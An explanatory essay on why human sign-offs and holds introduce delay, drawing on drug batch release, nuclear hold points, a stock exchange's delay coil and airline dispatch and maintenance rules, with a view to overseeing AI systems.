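# Why some human sign-offs are deliberately slow, and what that means for overseeing AI

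## What is a mandatory sign-off, and where does its delay come from?

A mandatory sign-off is a requirement that a qualified person approve a decision before it takes effect. Drug manufacturing, air travel, hospital care and nuclear construction all use some form of it, and lawmakers have begun to ask for it where software makes or recommends the decision. For example, when a factory has filled and sealed a batch of vials of an injectable drug, nobody may sell them yet, even if a hospital wants them. The vials stay in quarantine for 14 days while a laboratory incubates samples to see whether microbes grow, and then until a qualified person has reviewed the batch's records and signed. By the end, people know more about the drug and someone has put their name to it, although the drug itself has not improved.

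The signature here is the sign-off, which is the recorded approval of a named, qualified person. The decision is not allowed to take effect without it. The quarantine is the hold, which is the rule or mechanism that stops the decision from taking effect until the approval arrives. A process can require a signature without having a hold, and then someone can sign after the lorry has left. The review latency is the time from when a decision is ready for review to when it is allowed to take effect.

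Usually only a small part of a mandatory sign-off's delay comes from one careful person taking their time.

### Four kinds of waiting

Some of the latency is evidence time, which is time spent waiting for facts to exist. On day three of the incubation, even an expert can't know whether the samples will turn cloudy on day nine. Evidence time protects patients to the extent that the result could change the decision. If the company would ship the product regardless of the result, the 14-day wait would protect no one. The only ways to shorten evidence time are to find a faster test or to accept knowing less.

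Examination time is the part of the delay in which the reviewer studies the case. The reviewer can use it to find faults that already exist, such as a missing temperature reading or a deviation that somebody explained away, but not to learn facts that don't exist yet. A long delay doesn't guarantee much examination time, because a file can sit on a desk for a week and then be rubber-stamped, meaning that someone signs it after ten seconds without looking closely enough to find anything.

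Queue time is the wait for a reviewer to become free. Nobody is examining the case during that time, so the wait doesn't improve the decision, except occasionally when bad news happens to arrive before the review starts. A long queue can also make decisions worse, because it gives reviewers a reason to spend less time on each case. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of cases shortens the wait without cutting the time spent on examination.

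An imposed wait is a fixed minimum delay that applies whether or not anyone is reviewing. It finds no faults by itself, but while it runs, an affected person can object, the person who asked for the action can reconsider, or an attacker can lose patience. The wait is useful only if someone is in a position to use the time.

The four don't simply add up. If the steps run strictly one after another, the latency is evidence time plus queue time plus examination time, and an imposed wait acts as a floor under the total:

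latency = max(imposed wait, evidence + queue + examination)

A 24-hour minimum therefore adds nothing to a process that already takes three days, unless the clock starts only after the signature, in which case it adds a full day. Steps can also overlap. Suppose the drug's reviewer is busy for two days and then needs half a day with the records (the 14 days are real, but these two figures are invented). If the steps run one after another, the batch waits 16.5 days. If the reviewer reads the production records while the samples incubate, and only has to glance at the test result at the end, the batch waits barely more than 14 days. When the steps run in sequence, a reviewer who reads twice as fast saves a quarter of a day, or about 1.5 percent of the wait. People who want to speed up a sign-off often start with the reviewer, but in a case like this few changes would save less time.

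### The hold point

The clearest legal definition of a hold comes from American nuclear construction. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1970 and was last amended in March 2026, sets quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Criterion X describes "mandatory inspection hold points". These are stages that a representative of the company applying for or holding the licence must witness or inspect, and "beyond which work shall not proceed without the consent of its designated representative".

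Suppose a contractor has welded a pipe that concrete will later cover. Once the pour starts, nobody can reach the weld, so the company puts a hold point into the work plan just before it. The welders stop there while the company's representative inspects the weld and decides whether to consent to the pour.

Criterion X requires the company to mark hold points in the appropriate documents if a job needs them, but it does not specify which jobs do. The company's own representative gives the consent, and no government inspector needs to be present. The criterion also sets no duration for the hold, so a representative who arrives within five minutes satisfies it as well as one who arrives days later. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee and certificate holder inspection* rule for spent nuclear fuel repeats this wording almost word for word, again without a duration.

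The appendix does specify who inspects and how free they are to refuse. The inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work. People in quality assurance must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". This wording comes close to stating the danger that the person who can stop the work will be under pressure not to. Inspection records must identify the inspector, the result and whether it was acceptable. Tags or stamps must show what has passed, so that nobody bypasses an inspection by accident. The appendix also creates a hold for evidence, because nobody may install or use purchased material until the paperwork showing that it meets its specification is at the site.

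The regulation includes every element of a sign-off but doesn't require it to be slow. Its drafters evidently wanted work to stop, and wanted someone with no stake in the schedule to decide when it restarts. If the stop is long, that is because of staffing and planning. The NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator) has proposed letting licensees use a newer, internationally aligned quality standard instead.

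### Slowness on purpose

In some systems, however, the designers wanted the delay. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects several examples from computing, a field that teaches students early on to eliminate inefficiency.

Ohm and Frankle's leading example is IEX, a stock exchange. All trading communication with IEX has to pass through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a metal box the size of a shoebox, which takes 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay is meant to prevent a kind of high-frequency trading in which a firm uses its privileged position in the network to get ahead of someone else's pending order and move the price against them. IEX says the delay makes the market fair, while the high-frequency traders say IEX is being unfair by taking away an advantage they paid for.

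The exchange could have produced the same delay far more cheaply with a line of software, but Ohm and Frankle think the cable's inflexibility was the attraction. Nobody can shorten the delay from a keyboard, and an outside expert could trace the wiring in a few hours and confirm that every message goes through the box. Nobody needs to check whether a given trader has waited, because any message that arrives must have made the trip. The cable is therefore a very good hold, although it involves no sign-off.

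Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system in terms of two problems. The basic problem has a mechanical test of success, such as whether orders reach the exchange. The enhanced problem is a related one whose success depends partly on human judgement or values, such as whether the trading is fair. A desirably inefficient system uses more time, energy or space than it needs to solve the basic problem, and does so in order to address the enhanced one. An ordinary trade-off, such as a large car burning more fuel because it carries more luggage, doesn't qualify, because fuel use and luggage capacity can both be measured without appealing to anyone's values.

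Ohm and Frankle report economists' objection that these designs are efficient solutions to a different problem. They answer that the contrast with the simpler problem is what makes the designs worth noticing. That seems a fair defence of calling the designs inefficient, but the economists' point is more useful for judging a sign-off. If a delay is an efficient way to get some protection, there should be no quicker way to get the same protection. Where there is one, the extra time is wasted, even if it looks prudent.

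The concept also fits human review less well than its name suggests. Ohm and Frankle treat non-digital systems only as analogues, which excludes the quarantined vials. They also exclude systems that only slow a computer down to human speed. Their example is a racing game that could run the whole race almost instantly but runs slowly so that a person can play. Much human review of software resembles this game. The program waits because people read slowly, and nothing would be lost if they read faster and it waited less.

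Their other everyday example, the smartphone lock, is closer to what people hope for from a slow approval. After a few wrong passcodes, the phone makes the user wait, and the wait grows with each further mistake. An owner who mistypes loses a few seconds, while a thief who has to try thousands of combinations has no realistic chance of getting in. The designer can adjust how much the rule slows each of them by changing when the delays start and how fast they grow. The rule works because the thief needs many attempts, so it doesn't stop a thief who has watched the owner type the code.

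### What the person is there for

If a coil of cable can impose a delay, why put a person in the way? Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, start from the complaint that policymakers who require a human seldom say what they want the human to do. They define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision that an algorithm makes or informs. Over forty US government policies call for human oversight or involvement of some sort in such decisions, by a count they take from the scholar Ben Green. The three law professors then list nine roles the person might play:

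- corrective: catching the system's mistakes, fitting its answer to the individual case, or countering its bias
- resilience: taking over, or shutting the system down, when it fails
- justificatory: giving reasons that the people affected can accept or contest
- dignitary: sparing people the indignity of having only a machine decide about them
- accountability: being the one who is liable or to blame
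- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risk
- friction: slowing things down
- "warm body": keeping a human in a job
- interface: helping users deal with the system

The list of nine roles is meant as illustrative, and one person often fills several of them. Only some of the roles are meant to improve decisions. A regulator might want a person involved even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

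Friction is the role that corresponds to deliberate slowness. Crootof and colleagues observe that many harms come from the speed of algorithms, so a human's relative slowness can be a benefit. They suggest that regulators could blunt high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Even if approval took only a second, it would delay a trade nearly 3,000 times as long as the IEX coil does. The friction would be the same if the person were bad at judging trades, or approved every one without looking at it.

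In the corrective role that would be a complete failure. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the role's value with MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't monitor, charged them with fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 percent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure what reviewers add. It still suggests that review helps, though nearly half of the reviewed determinations were false accusations. Neither figure depends on how long the reviewers took. Crootof and colleagues point out that a corrective reviewer must be able to change the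 result.

Accountability concerns who answers for the decision, and it depends partly on time. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". Without that time, the person who signs the form becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who soaks up the blame for an outcome they could not affect. From the outside, it is hard to tell a liability sponge from someone who is legitimately responsible, because both leave a signature.

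A person in a stand-in role serves as proof that somebody took precautions, whether or not that person corrects anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently in this position, but they give no count. Their article, like Ohm and Frankle's, is a work of classification and legal argument. A stand-in who handles sign-offs still has a queue, so the public can wait through the full delay without getting any examination.

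Two thought experiments help separate these roles. If a timer replaced the reviewer and released every case after the same interval, the friction would remain and might even improve, since a timer never gets tired or lets a friend through early. Correction and accountability would be lost, and so would the stand-in, though that was only an appearance. If the replacement were instead a reviewer who was just as good and just as answerable but took no time, correction and accountability would be as strong as before, but there would be no friction.

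Real sign-offs are rarely so pure, so for each one we need to ask whether the delay is itself protective or only a by-product of something that is. For the vials it looks like a by-product, because an equally reliable sterility test that took an hour would leave patients just as safe. At IEX, the delay provides all of the protection. A nuclear hold point requires a stop but doesn't specify how long, so we can't tell from its text alone which kind of delay it involves, and many sign-off rules are written the same way. The distinction determines which sign-offs can safely be sped up, including those for an AI system's actions. A by-product delay can shrink as soon as someone finds a faster way to do the protective part, but when the delay itself protects, a faster reviewer makes the system less safe, however good the reviewer is.

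## Why does a batch of medicine wait for a qualified person's signature?

Under European Union rules, nobody may sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. A QP is a specialist who acts for the manufacturer or importer and takes responsibility for individual batches. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives the detailed guidance. It is part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard for running a medicine factory.

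The Commission divides release into three steps. Staff first check the manufacture and testing of the batch against the company's release procedures. A QP then certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorisation, the licence that describes how the company makes and tests the product. Finally, the company moves the batch into saleable stock or exports it.

Until the QP certifies the batch, it should stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another site that the regulator has approved. Companies should guard against early release, for example with a separate, labelled storage area or a validated computer system, and keep these safeguards in place when the batch changes sites. The QP must notify the warehouse formally and unambiguously, so a phone call saying that everything looks fine would not be enough to release the batch.

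The hold prevents a batch from being sold but not from being moved. A lorry can carry the vials to another approved warehouse while the laboratory finishes its tests, so the journey doesn't lengthen the wait.

Annex 16 sets no minimum time for any of the three steps, so a QP could certify a batch within an hour if its file were in order. For most sterile injections, though, the file can't be in order for at least two weeks because of the sterility test.

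### What the sterility test can detect

The test looks for living microbes by trying to grow them. USP's *Sterility Tests*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia's medicine standards, describes the usual method. A technician passes the contents of the sample vials through a membrane with pores at most 0.45 micrometres wide, which traps any microbes. The technician then cuts the membrane in half and puts each half in a different nutrient broth. One broth, at 30 to 35 °C, is mainly for bacteria that live without oxygen. The other, at about 22.5 °C, suits fungi and bacteria that need oxygen. Both incubate for "not less than 14 days" while technicians check them at intervals for cloudiness, the usual sign of contamination.

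When laboratories check that a sterility-test broth works, they add no more than 100 microbes of a known strain and expect visible growth within three days for bacteria and five for fungi. A badly contaminated batch may therefore fail in the first week, but a clean one can't pass before day 14, presumably because some microbes grow slowly or arrive in poor condition. If the drug itself clouds the broth, technicians move a portion to fresh broth on day 14 and wait at least four more days. *Recommendation on Sterility Testing* (2007), written by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, for its inspectors, also specifies 14 days but recommends seven more for a cloudy product.

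All this waiting produces evidence about very few vials. For injectable drugs in batches of more than 500 containers, Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2006), gives the minimum sample as 2 percent of the batch or 20 containers, whichever is fewer. A batch of 10,000 vials therefore needs no larger a sample than a batch of 1,000. If a vial holds too little to share between the two broths, the laboratory takes 20 vials for each. The test uses up the vials, so a company that tested them all would have none left to sell.

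Suppose that 1 percent of the vials in a large batch contain microbes, scattered at random, and that the test catches every contaminated vial it is given. Each sampled vial then has a 99 percent chance of being clean. The laboratory misses the fault if all 20 are clean:

chance of a miss = (1 − 0.01)^20 = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If 1 percent of the vials in a batch are contaminated, or about 100 in a batch of 10,000, the batch still passes about 82 percent of the time. The TGA's table gives the corresponding chance of detection as 18 percent. If only one vial in a thousand is contaminated, the chance of missing the contamination rises to 98 percent.

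Testing more vials improves the odds of catching a fault, but slowly. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the 1 percent fault, the laboratory would need to test 299 vials. For drugs sterilised in their final container, PIC/S gives the usual minimum standard as a one-in-a-million chance that any given unit is non-sterile. Catching a fault that rare with the same confidence would take about three million vials.

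A longer incubation wouldn't help with this problem. If all 20 sampled vials are clean, they will still be clean after 28 days. The 14 days give microbes in the sample time to grow enough to be detected, but they can't reveal microbes in the other 9,980 vials.

Choosing the vials carefully helps, because contamination is often not scattered at random. If a machine breaks down and someone has to reach into the filling line, the next hundred vials may be contaminated. A random sample of 20 from 10,000 would probably miss them. The TGA therefore wants the sample to include the first vial after any breakdown, and PIC/S wants samples from at least the beginning, middle and end of the filling run. Both instructions depend on honest production records, because samplers can't pick the first vial after a stoppage that an operator didn't write down.

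The test is still useful for catching large failures, such as those the TGA lists from technical malfunction, human error and mix-ups between sterilised and non-sterilised goods. If one of these left a fifth of the vials contaminated, 20 samples would miss it only about 1 percent of the time. For smaller faults, a pass is weak evidence. USP cautions that a satisfactory result means only that the laboratory found no microbes in the sample it examined. In the TGA's view, the manufacturer has to ensure sterility during processing, because the laboratory can't guarantee it afterwards.

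Someone must also judge whether a failed test was valid. Before 1998, the British and European method allowed a laboratory to repeat a failed test, in case the operator had introduced the contamination. This gave a batch with a real fault a second chance to pass. In the 20-vial example, the chance of rejecting it falls from 0.18 to 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03. A laboratory may now repeat the test only if it can clearly show that the first one was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product.

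Some failures, however, are the laboratory's fault. According to the TGA's statistics, skilled operators can keep accidental contamination down to one in 5,000 control inoculations. At that rate, a test that puts 20 vials into two broths each would give a false alarm about once in 125 runs. Someone has to decide whether a given failure is a false alarm, and a company with an expensive batch in quarantine has a financial incentive to conclude that it is.

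### What the signature covers

Since the test proves so little, the QP must also be satisfied with how the factory made the batch. Paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16 requires the QP personally to ensure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification and that the company has met any additional duties under national law, and to record the certification in a register. Paragraph 1.7 lists 21 further points for which the QP is responsible, although trained staff or third parties may do the work.

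This isn't the division most people would guess. The three personal duties are largely administrative, and nearly everything that could reveal a fault in the vials is on the list that the QP may delegate. A QP may leave it to others to check that:

- the records are complete, with the right people's endorsement, and all required checks during production took place
- manufacturing and testing match the marketing authorisation, and the processes remain in their validated state
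- investigations into the batch have gone far enough to support certification
- auditors have inspected the sites that made and tested the medicine and its active ingredient
- ingredients and packaging came from the right sources and met their specifications
- current complaints, investigations or recalls don't undermine the case for release

Only one of the 21 points directly concerns whether the finished product's test data meet its specification. Most of the others cover the process, the suppliers and the people. That emphasis makes sense given the sampling arithmetic, because reliable sterilisation protects all 10,000 vials, including those that no laboratory will open.

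A QP can't personally observe all this, so the Commission accepts that QPs will rely on the company's quality system, meaning the procedures, training, audits and records that keep production under control. But the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Trusting a supplier because it passed an audit years ago would not meet that standard, and the Commission expects repeat audits at a frequency that depends on risk. Where a third party carries out the audit, the QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and should have access to the documents behind it. If the audit could critically affect product quality, the QP should know its outcome before certifying the batch.

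MHRA's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), a set of answers by an inspector at Britain's medicines regulator, explains how an importer can check whether to rely on samples that the overseas factory has picked and sent. The inspector recommends testing those samples alongside others that the importer takes after the goods arrive, until the results justify relying on the factory's samples alone. After that, the importer should keep checking some batches, choosing them at random without telling the factory in advance which ones. Advance notice would let a factory that had been sending only its best vials prepare for the check and do well. If a result is unexpected, the importer should ask whether it can still rely on the factory's sampling at all.

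Larger supply chains involve several QPs. If one EU factory fills the vials and another packs them, a QP at the first site can sign a confirmation that its part complied with the rules. The QP who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation and share responsibility, provided all parties have formally agreed on each party's responsibilities, including who assesses deviations. This avoids repeated examination, but the certifying QP may never have seen the filling line.

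By signing, the QP therefore vouches that other people did the work properly and that there are good grounds for believing them. This covers more than a test result but less than a personal inspection. Crootof and colleagues counted power, information, judgment and time among the conditions for legitimately holding someone responsible. Annex 16 provides for the first three to some extent. The QP can withhold the signature, is entitled to see audit reports and other documents, and must know the relevant production steps in detail. The annex doesn't address how much time the QP needs or how many batches one QP may certify in a day. A hurried QP could satisfy the personal duties in paragraph 1.6 and rely on others for the rest under paragraph 1.7.

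### When production departs from the plan

The QP's judgement matters most when something has gone wrong but the product still passes its tests. Suppose the licence requires a solution to be mixed for 30 minutes, but a faulty timer stops the mixer after 27, and the finished drug still meets every specification. Strict compliance would require the company to destroy the batch, while a rule based only on test results would allow its release without further review.

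Section 3 of Annex 16 lets the QP consider certifying the batch if the departure was unexpected and the ingredients, packaging and finished product all meet their registered specifications. The company should investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause. It also has to assess the possible effect on quality, safety and efficacy and find it negligible. It should consider adding the batch to its stability programme, which tests whether a medicine keeps its quality during storage. The Commission warns that, for biological medicines, deviations can affect safety and efficacy in unexpected ways. To keep using the changed process, the company may have to apply for a change to the licence.

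Someone has to judge what counts as "negligible", and how much judgement that takes depends on the kind of deviation. Chemical tests may give good evidence that three minutes less mixing did no harm. If a glove tore beside the filling needles, a passed sterility test is weak evidence that the batch is safe, as the 82 percent calculation shows. The QP would need evidence about the tear itself, such as when it happened, which vials were exposed and what air and surface samples from that hour showed. Gathering this evidence takes time, and no regulation could state in advance how much.

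A buyer can't see any of this from the certificate. On the Commission's model certificate, the QP declares that all manufacturing stages were "in full compliance" with GMP and, within the EU, with the marketing authorisation. The form has a place for the QP's name, signature and date, but no entry for deviations. A batch that raised no questions can therefore have the same wording on its certificate as one that took a week of argument. The difference is in the company's records, which is one reason for the register. Companies must keep it for at least five years and make it available to inspectors. One stated purpose of controlling release is to make the QPs and records behind a batch easy to identify if a defect or recall follows.

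### The American rule, without a named person

American rules impose much the same hold but give the decision to the company's quality control unit. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (the eCFR is the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations) gives the unit authority to approve or reject drug products, and to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that the company fully investigated any that did. The company's written procedures set out how the unit does this, and the section doesn't require an individual with the legal standing of a QP.

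The two systems are otherwise similar. The eCFR requires companies to quarantine drug products until the quality control unit releases them, and to test every batch they present as sterile. Laboratory results must show that a batch meets its final specifications before release, with an exception for sterility tests of short-lived radioactive drugs. The company must reject a product that fails its specifications, but may reprocess the material and test it again.

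The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the quality control unit to review and approve all production and control records before the batch leaves. It requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield outside the permitted range. If a tank holds enough solution for 10,000 vials and the line fills 10,600, the vials might all pass a visual check, but they may contain too little drug, or someone may have added too much water. The investigation must cover other batches that the same problem may have affected, and it is required even if the company has already distributed the drug.

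The American rule includes the hold and the recorded approval from the earlier definition of a sign-off, but it is less strict about the named person. This affects accountability more than speed, because an American quality unit waits the same two weeks to see whether microbes grow. It may have more flexibility when one reviewer is away, though an EU company can also employ several QPs.

Some regulators outside the EU have moved towards the European model. Citeline's *PIC/S Wants To Know* reports that PIC/S, which then had 54 member inspectorates, had declined for years to adopt the EU provision on designated release personnel before asking its non-EU members to consult on it. The PIC/S guide (2026) now has its own annex on "Authorised person and batch release". This shows growing support for having an identifiable person answer for each batch, but only a comparison of results could show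 whether named individuals catch more bad batches than quality units do.

### One batch, day by day

The following timeline is for an imaginary EU batch of 10,000 vials. The 14-day incubation comes from the pharmacopoeia, and the other durations are invented. Day 0 is when the line seals the last vial and the batch enters quarantine.

| Day | What happens | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Sample vials wait for a place in the test laboratory | Queue |
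| 1 to 15 | Samples incubate, with checks for cloudiness along the way | Evidence |
| 2 to 4 | Chemists measure the identity and strength of the drug | Evidence, during incubation |
| 6 to 7 | A reviewer reads the production records and finds an unexplained 11-minute stop on the filling line | Examination, during incubation |
| 7 to 10 | Investigators interview operators and retrieve machine and air-monitoring data | Evidence and examination, during incubation |
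| 15 to 15.5 | A second analyst checks the final sterility reading and the test records | Examination |
| 15.5 to 17 | The complete file waits for the QP, who is busy with other batches | Queue |
| 17 to 17.5 | The QP studies the file, including the investigation, certifies the batch and signs the register | Examination |
| 17.5 | The warehouse receives formal notice and moves the vials into saleable stock | The hold ends |

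The batch waits 17.5 days, made up of 14 days of evidence time, 2.5 days of queue time and one day of examination time. The reading and the investigation on days 6 to 10 don't lengthen the wait, because they happen during the incubation.

That would change if nobody opened the production records until the sterility result came back. The day of reading and the three-day investigation would then push release to day 21.5. The delay would make neither the QP nor the patients safer, because an examination that runs during the incubation can be as thorough as one that starts afterwards, as long as the QP sees any late findings before signing. Early reading can also improve the test. If the reviewer finds the 11-minute stop while the relevant vials are still in quarantine, the company can examine more of them instead of relying on the original 20.

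If a medicine is imported from a country that has no recognition agreement with the EU, the QP must also ensure that a laboratory in a member state has analysed the batch and measured the amount of each active ingredient. With a scientific justification, the importer may take samples at the overseas factory and send them separately, so that the laboratory can start before the main shipment arrives. The importer must then show that the samples still represent the shipped goods after their weeks at sea.

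The wait for the QP is easier to shorten than the incubation. GMP Publishing, a trade publisher, reports that European Medicines Agency guidance lets a QP certify batches remotely if the national authority accepts it. Regulators are considering going further for medicinal gases. The trade article *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that a concept paper on revising the rules for these gases mentions remote or even retrospective certification, partly because QPs are in limited supply. Remote certification would save travel time and keep the review before the sale, but retrospective certification would let the QP sign after the product had left.

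## Who has to agree before an airliner departs?

The people who approve a flight have to do it shortly before departure, because the flight plan depends on a weather forecast that may be wrong within hours. A batch of vials, by contrast, can wait in quarantine for two weeks without harm.

The captain and an aircraft dispatcher both have to agree before a scheduled American flight departs. The regulations call the captain the pilot in command. The dispatcher plans flights from the ground and follows their progress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* require a dispatcher to specifically authorise each domestic flight before it starts, except after a short planned stop along the way. If mechanics have worked on the aircraft, someone also has to sign for their work before it flies again.

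### Weather, fuel and broken equipment

A dispatcher must be "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather along the route before releasing a flight. The dispatcher must also give the captain all available reports and forecasts of weather that may affect safety, and current information about airport conditions and faulty navigation facilities. For a flight on instruments, the forecasts must show that the weather at the destination will be at or above the authorised minimum when the aircraft arrives.

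Forecasts can be wrong, so the release usually names an alternate airport. A domestic flight can do without one only if the forecast for the destination shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least 3 miles for at least an hour before and after the arrival time. If the forecasts for the destination and the first alternate are both marginal, the dispatcher must add another. When the weather is bad at the departure airport, a twin-engine aircraft also needs an alternate within an hour's flight on one engine, because it might be unable to return if an engine fails just after take-off.

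The choice of alternates feeds into the fuel calculation. A domestic flight must carry enough to reach its destination, then to reach the most distant alternate, and then to fly for another 45 minutes. The calculation must also take account of wind, expected traffic delays, a possible missed approach and anything else that might delay the landing. Suppose a two-hour flight burns 2,400 kg of fuel an hour and its alternate is half an hour beyond the destination (all invented figures). Before those allowances, it needs:

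fuel = 2,400 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 7,800 kg

If the forecast improves enough that the flight needs no alternate, the minimum falls to 6,600 kg. A computer could do this part of the review, since it is arithmetic. It takes judgement to decide how much to trust a forecast of 2,100 feet and whether to carry the other 1,200 kg anyway.

An aircraft can depart with some equipment out of action. Each airline can use a minimum equipment list, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the US regulator), which sets out the instruments and equipment that can be broken and the conditions that then apply. The list cannot include anything essential to safe flight under all conditions, and the pilot must have access to records of what is broken. If an air-conditioning fault forces the aircraft to fly lower than usual, it will burn more fuel, and the dispatcher has to redo the fuel calculation.

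The resulting document is short. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatch release* allows it to take any form but requires it to identify the aircraft and trip, list the airports and alternates, and give the type of operation and minimum fuel. It must also contain or have attached the latest weather information available when the captain and dispatcher sign.

### Two people who can each say no

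The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows the captain and dispatcher to sign "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". This is stricter than requiring two signatures, because a captain who is happy with the plan but knows that the dispatcher has doubts is not allowed to sign.

The captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. *Responsibility for operational control*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the dispatcher to cancel the flight or change its plan if either of them thinks it can't operate safely as planned. Either can therefore stop the flight without persuading the other. It can then depart only once they have changed something, such as the route, fuel or departure time, and both are satisfied.

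A dispatcher may let someone else sign the release for a particular flight, but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. If a colleague signs while the dispatcher is on the phone to another crew, the dispatcher must already have decided to dispatch the flight. The EU's rules for medicines are nearly the reverse, since a Qualified Person must certify the batch personally but may leave most of the checking to others.

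The captain reviews a plan that the dispatcher has already prepared, using weather reports that the dispatcher has largely supplied. Safety engineers would not call this a fully independent check, in which a second person who didn't do the work reaches a judgement before seeing the first person's answer. If a storm warning is missing from the file, both may overlook the storm, so multiplying their separate chances of missing a fault doesn't give the chance that both will miss it. The captain does bring a different kind of knowledge, and will be on board.

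A right to refuse is also less effective if the employer pressures the person who holds it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, made recommendations on supporting pilots who have a dangerous malfunction in the air. One, which the FAA describes in an advisory circular on airline operations, was that the agency should tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. A suggestion from the company might strongly influence a pilot in that situation.

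### Approvals that expire

The dispatch rules set no minimum time for any of this, but several limit how old an approval can get. An international flight that has spent more than six hours on the ground at an intermediate airport needs a new dispatch before it continues. For a domestic flight, the original release covers a planned stop of no more than an hour.

A check for ice on the wings is valid for a much shorter time. After de-icing, an aircraft has a "holdover time", an estimate of how long the fluid will keep frost, ice and snow off. Once the maximum holdover time has passed, the airline has to de-ice the aircraft again, use another approved method to confirm that the wings are clean, or check them within five minutes before take-off. Even a very careful inspection an hour before departure could miss snow that settled afterwards, so adding a wait would make this approval less reliable.

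Approval also continues into the flight. The dispatcher must keep sending the captain new information about weather and facilities. If either concludes that the flight can't be completed safely, the captain may not continue towards the destination unless the captain thinks there is no safer option. Either can amend the release during the flight, and whoever does so must record the change. A decision to depart can usually be revised if the aircraft has enough fuel to land somewhere else, whereas a vial can't be put back into quarantine after a patient has received it.

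### Signing for repairs

Neither the captain nor the dispatcher can tell from the flight plan whether a mechanic used the right bolts last night, so they rely on other people's signatures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires each airline to list the jobs that need a separate inspection, known as required inspection items. The list must include at least those jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts.

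The person who did the work is not allowed to carry out the required inspection. The inspector must have the right training and authorisation, and must be supervised by an inspection unit during the inspection. The airline keeps a list of its inspectors by name, and must tell each of them in writing what they may inspect and the limits of their authority. It also needs procedures for reinspecting rejected work and for making sure that a shift change doesn't leave an inspection unfinished.

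Production staff may not overrule the inspector. If an inspector rejects a repair at five in the morning and the aircraft is due to leave at six, the maintenance manager who will have to explain the delay can't reverse that decision. The inspector's own supervisors can, and so can a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance. The protection is therefore limited, because that manager presumably cares about delays too. Even so, a mechanic under pressure can't get the aircraft released just by finding a sympathetic boss.

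After maintenance, the airline may not operate the aircraft until there is an airworthiness release or an entry in the aircraft's log. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an authorised mechanic or repairman to sign it and to certify that:

- the work followed the airline's manual
- an authorised person inspected every item that needed inspection and found the work satisfactory
- no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy
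- as far as this work is concerned, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation

An airline can state in its manual that a mechanic's signature stands for all four, so the page may contain only that signature. If the airline uses a release form, the captain gets a copy. The word "known" is a weak point because a mechanic can honestly certify an aircraft with a serious fault if nobody has found or recorded it.

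### Flight 5390 and its 90 bolts

On 10 June 1990, British Airways flight 5390 was climbing out of Birmingham towards Malaga with 87 people on board when its left windscreen blew out at about 17,300 feet. The escaping air dragged the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him, believing he was probably dead, while the co-pilot flew to Southampton and landed 22 minutes later. The captain survived with frostbite and several broken bones.

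Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found in its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992) that 84 of the 90 bolts holding the windscreen were about 0.026 inches too thin, and the other six were too short. A night shift manager had fitted the windscreen the day before the accident, which happened on the aircraft's next flight.

Two of the manager's usual engineers were away, so he decided to do the job himself. No flight needed the aircraft that day, and nobody had put pressure on him, but he wanted it ready for a team coming to wash it in the morning. He took one of the old bolts to the store and correctly identified its type. That type was slightly too short, although it had held the old windscreen in place for four years. The stores supervisor told him the job called for a different bolt but didn't press the point.

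The drawer held only four or five bolts of the type he wanted. He drove across the airfield to an unsupervised store, where the light was poor and the labels were faded, and matched bolts to the old one by eye. He didn't look up the part number in the parts catalogue, because he was satisfied with the old bolts and thought finding the right page would take too long. In later tests, the thinner bolts slipped in their nuts on average at less than a third of the tightening force the manual specified.

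British Airways' procedures, which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, the British regulator) had approved, let one authorised engineer do most jobs within his trade and sign for them with no independent check. On this type of aircraft, only work on the flight controls needed one. British rules also required a duplicate inspection of "vital points", where a single assembly error could lead to catastrophe, but they exempted older large aircraft such as this one. Even without the exemption, the windscreen probably wouldn't have needed a duplicate inspection. The CAA said that "vital points" meant single points, usually in a control system, and not structures with many fasteners, and the manufacturer wouldn't have expected the windscreen to be listed as one.

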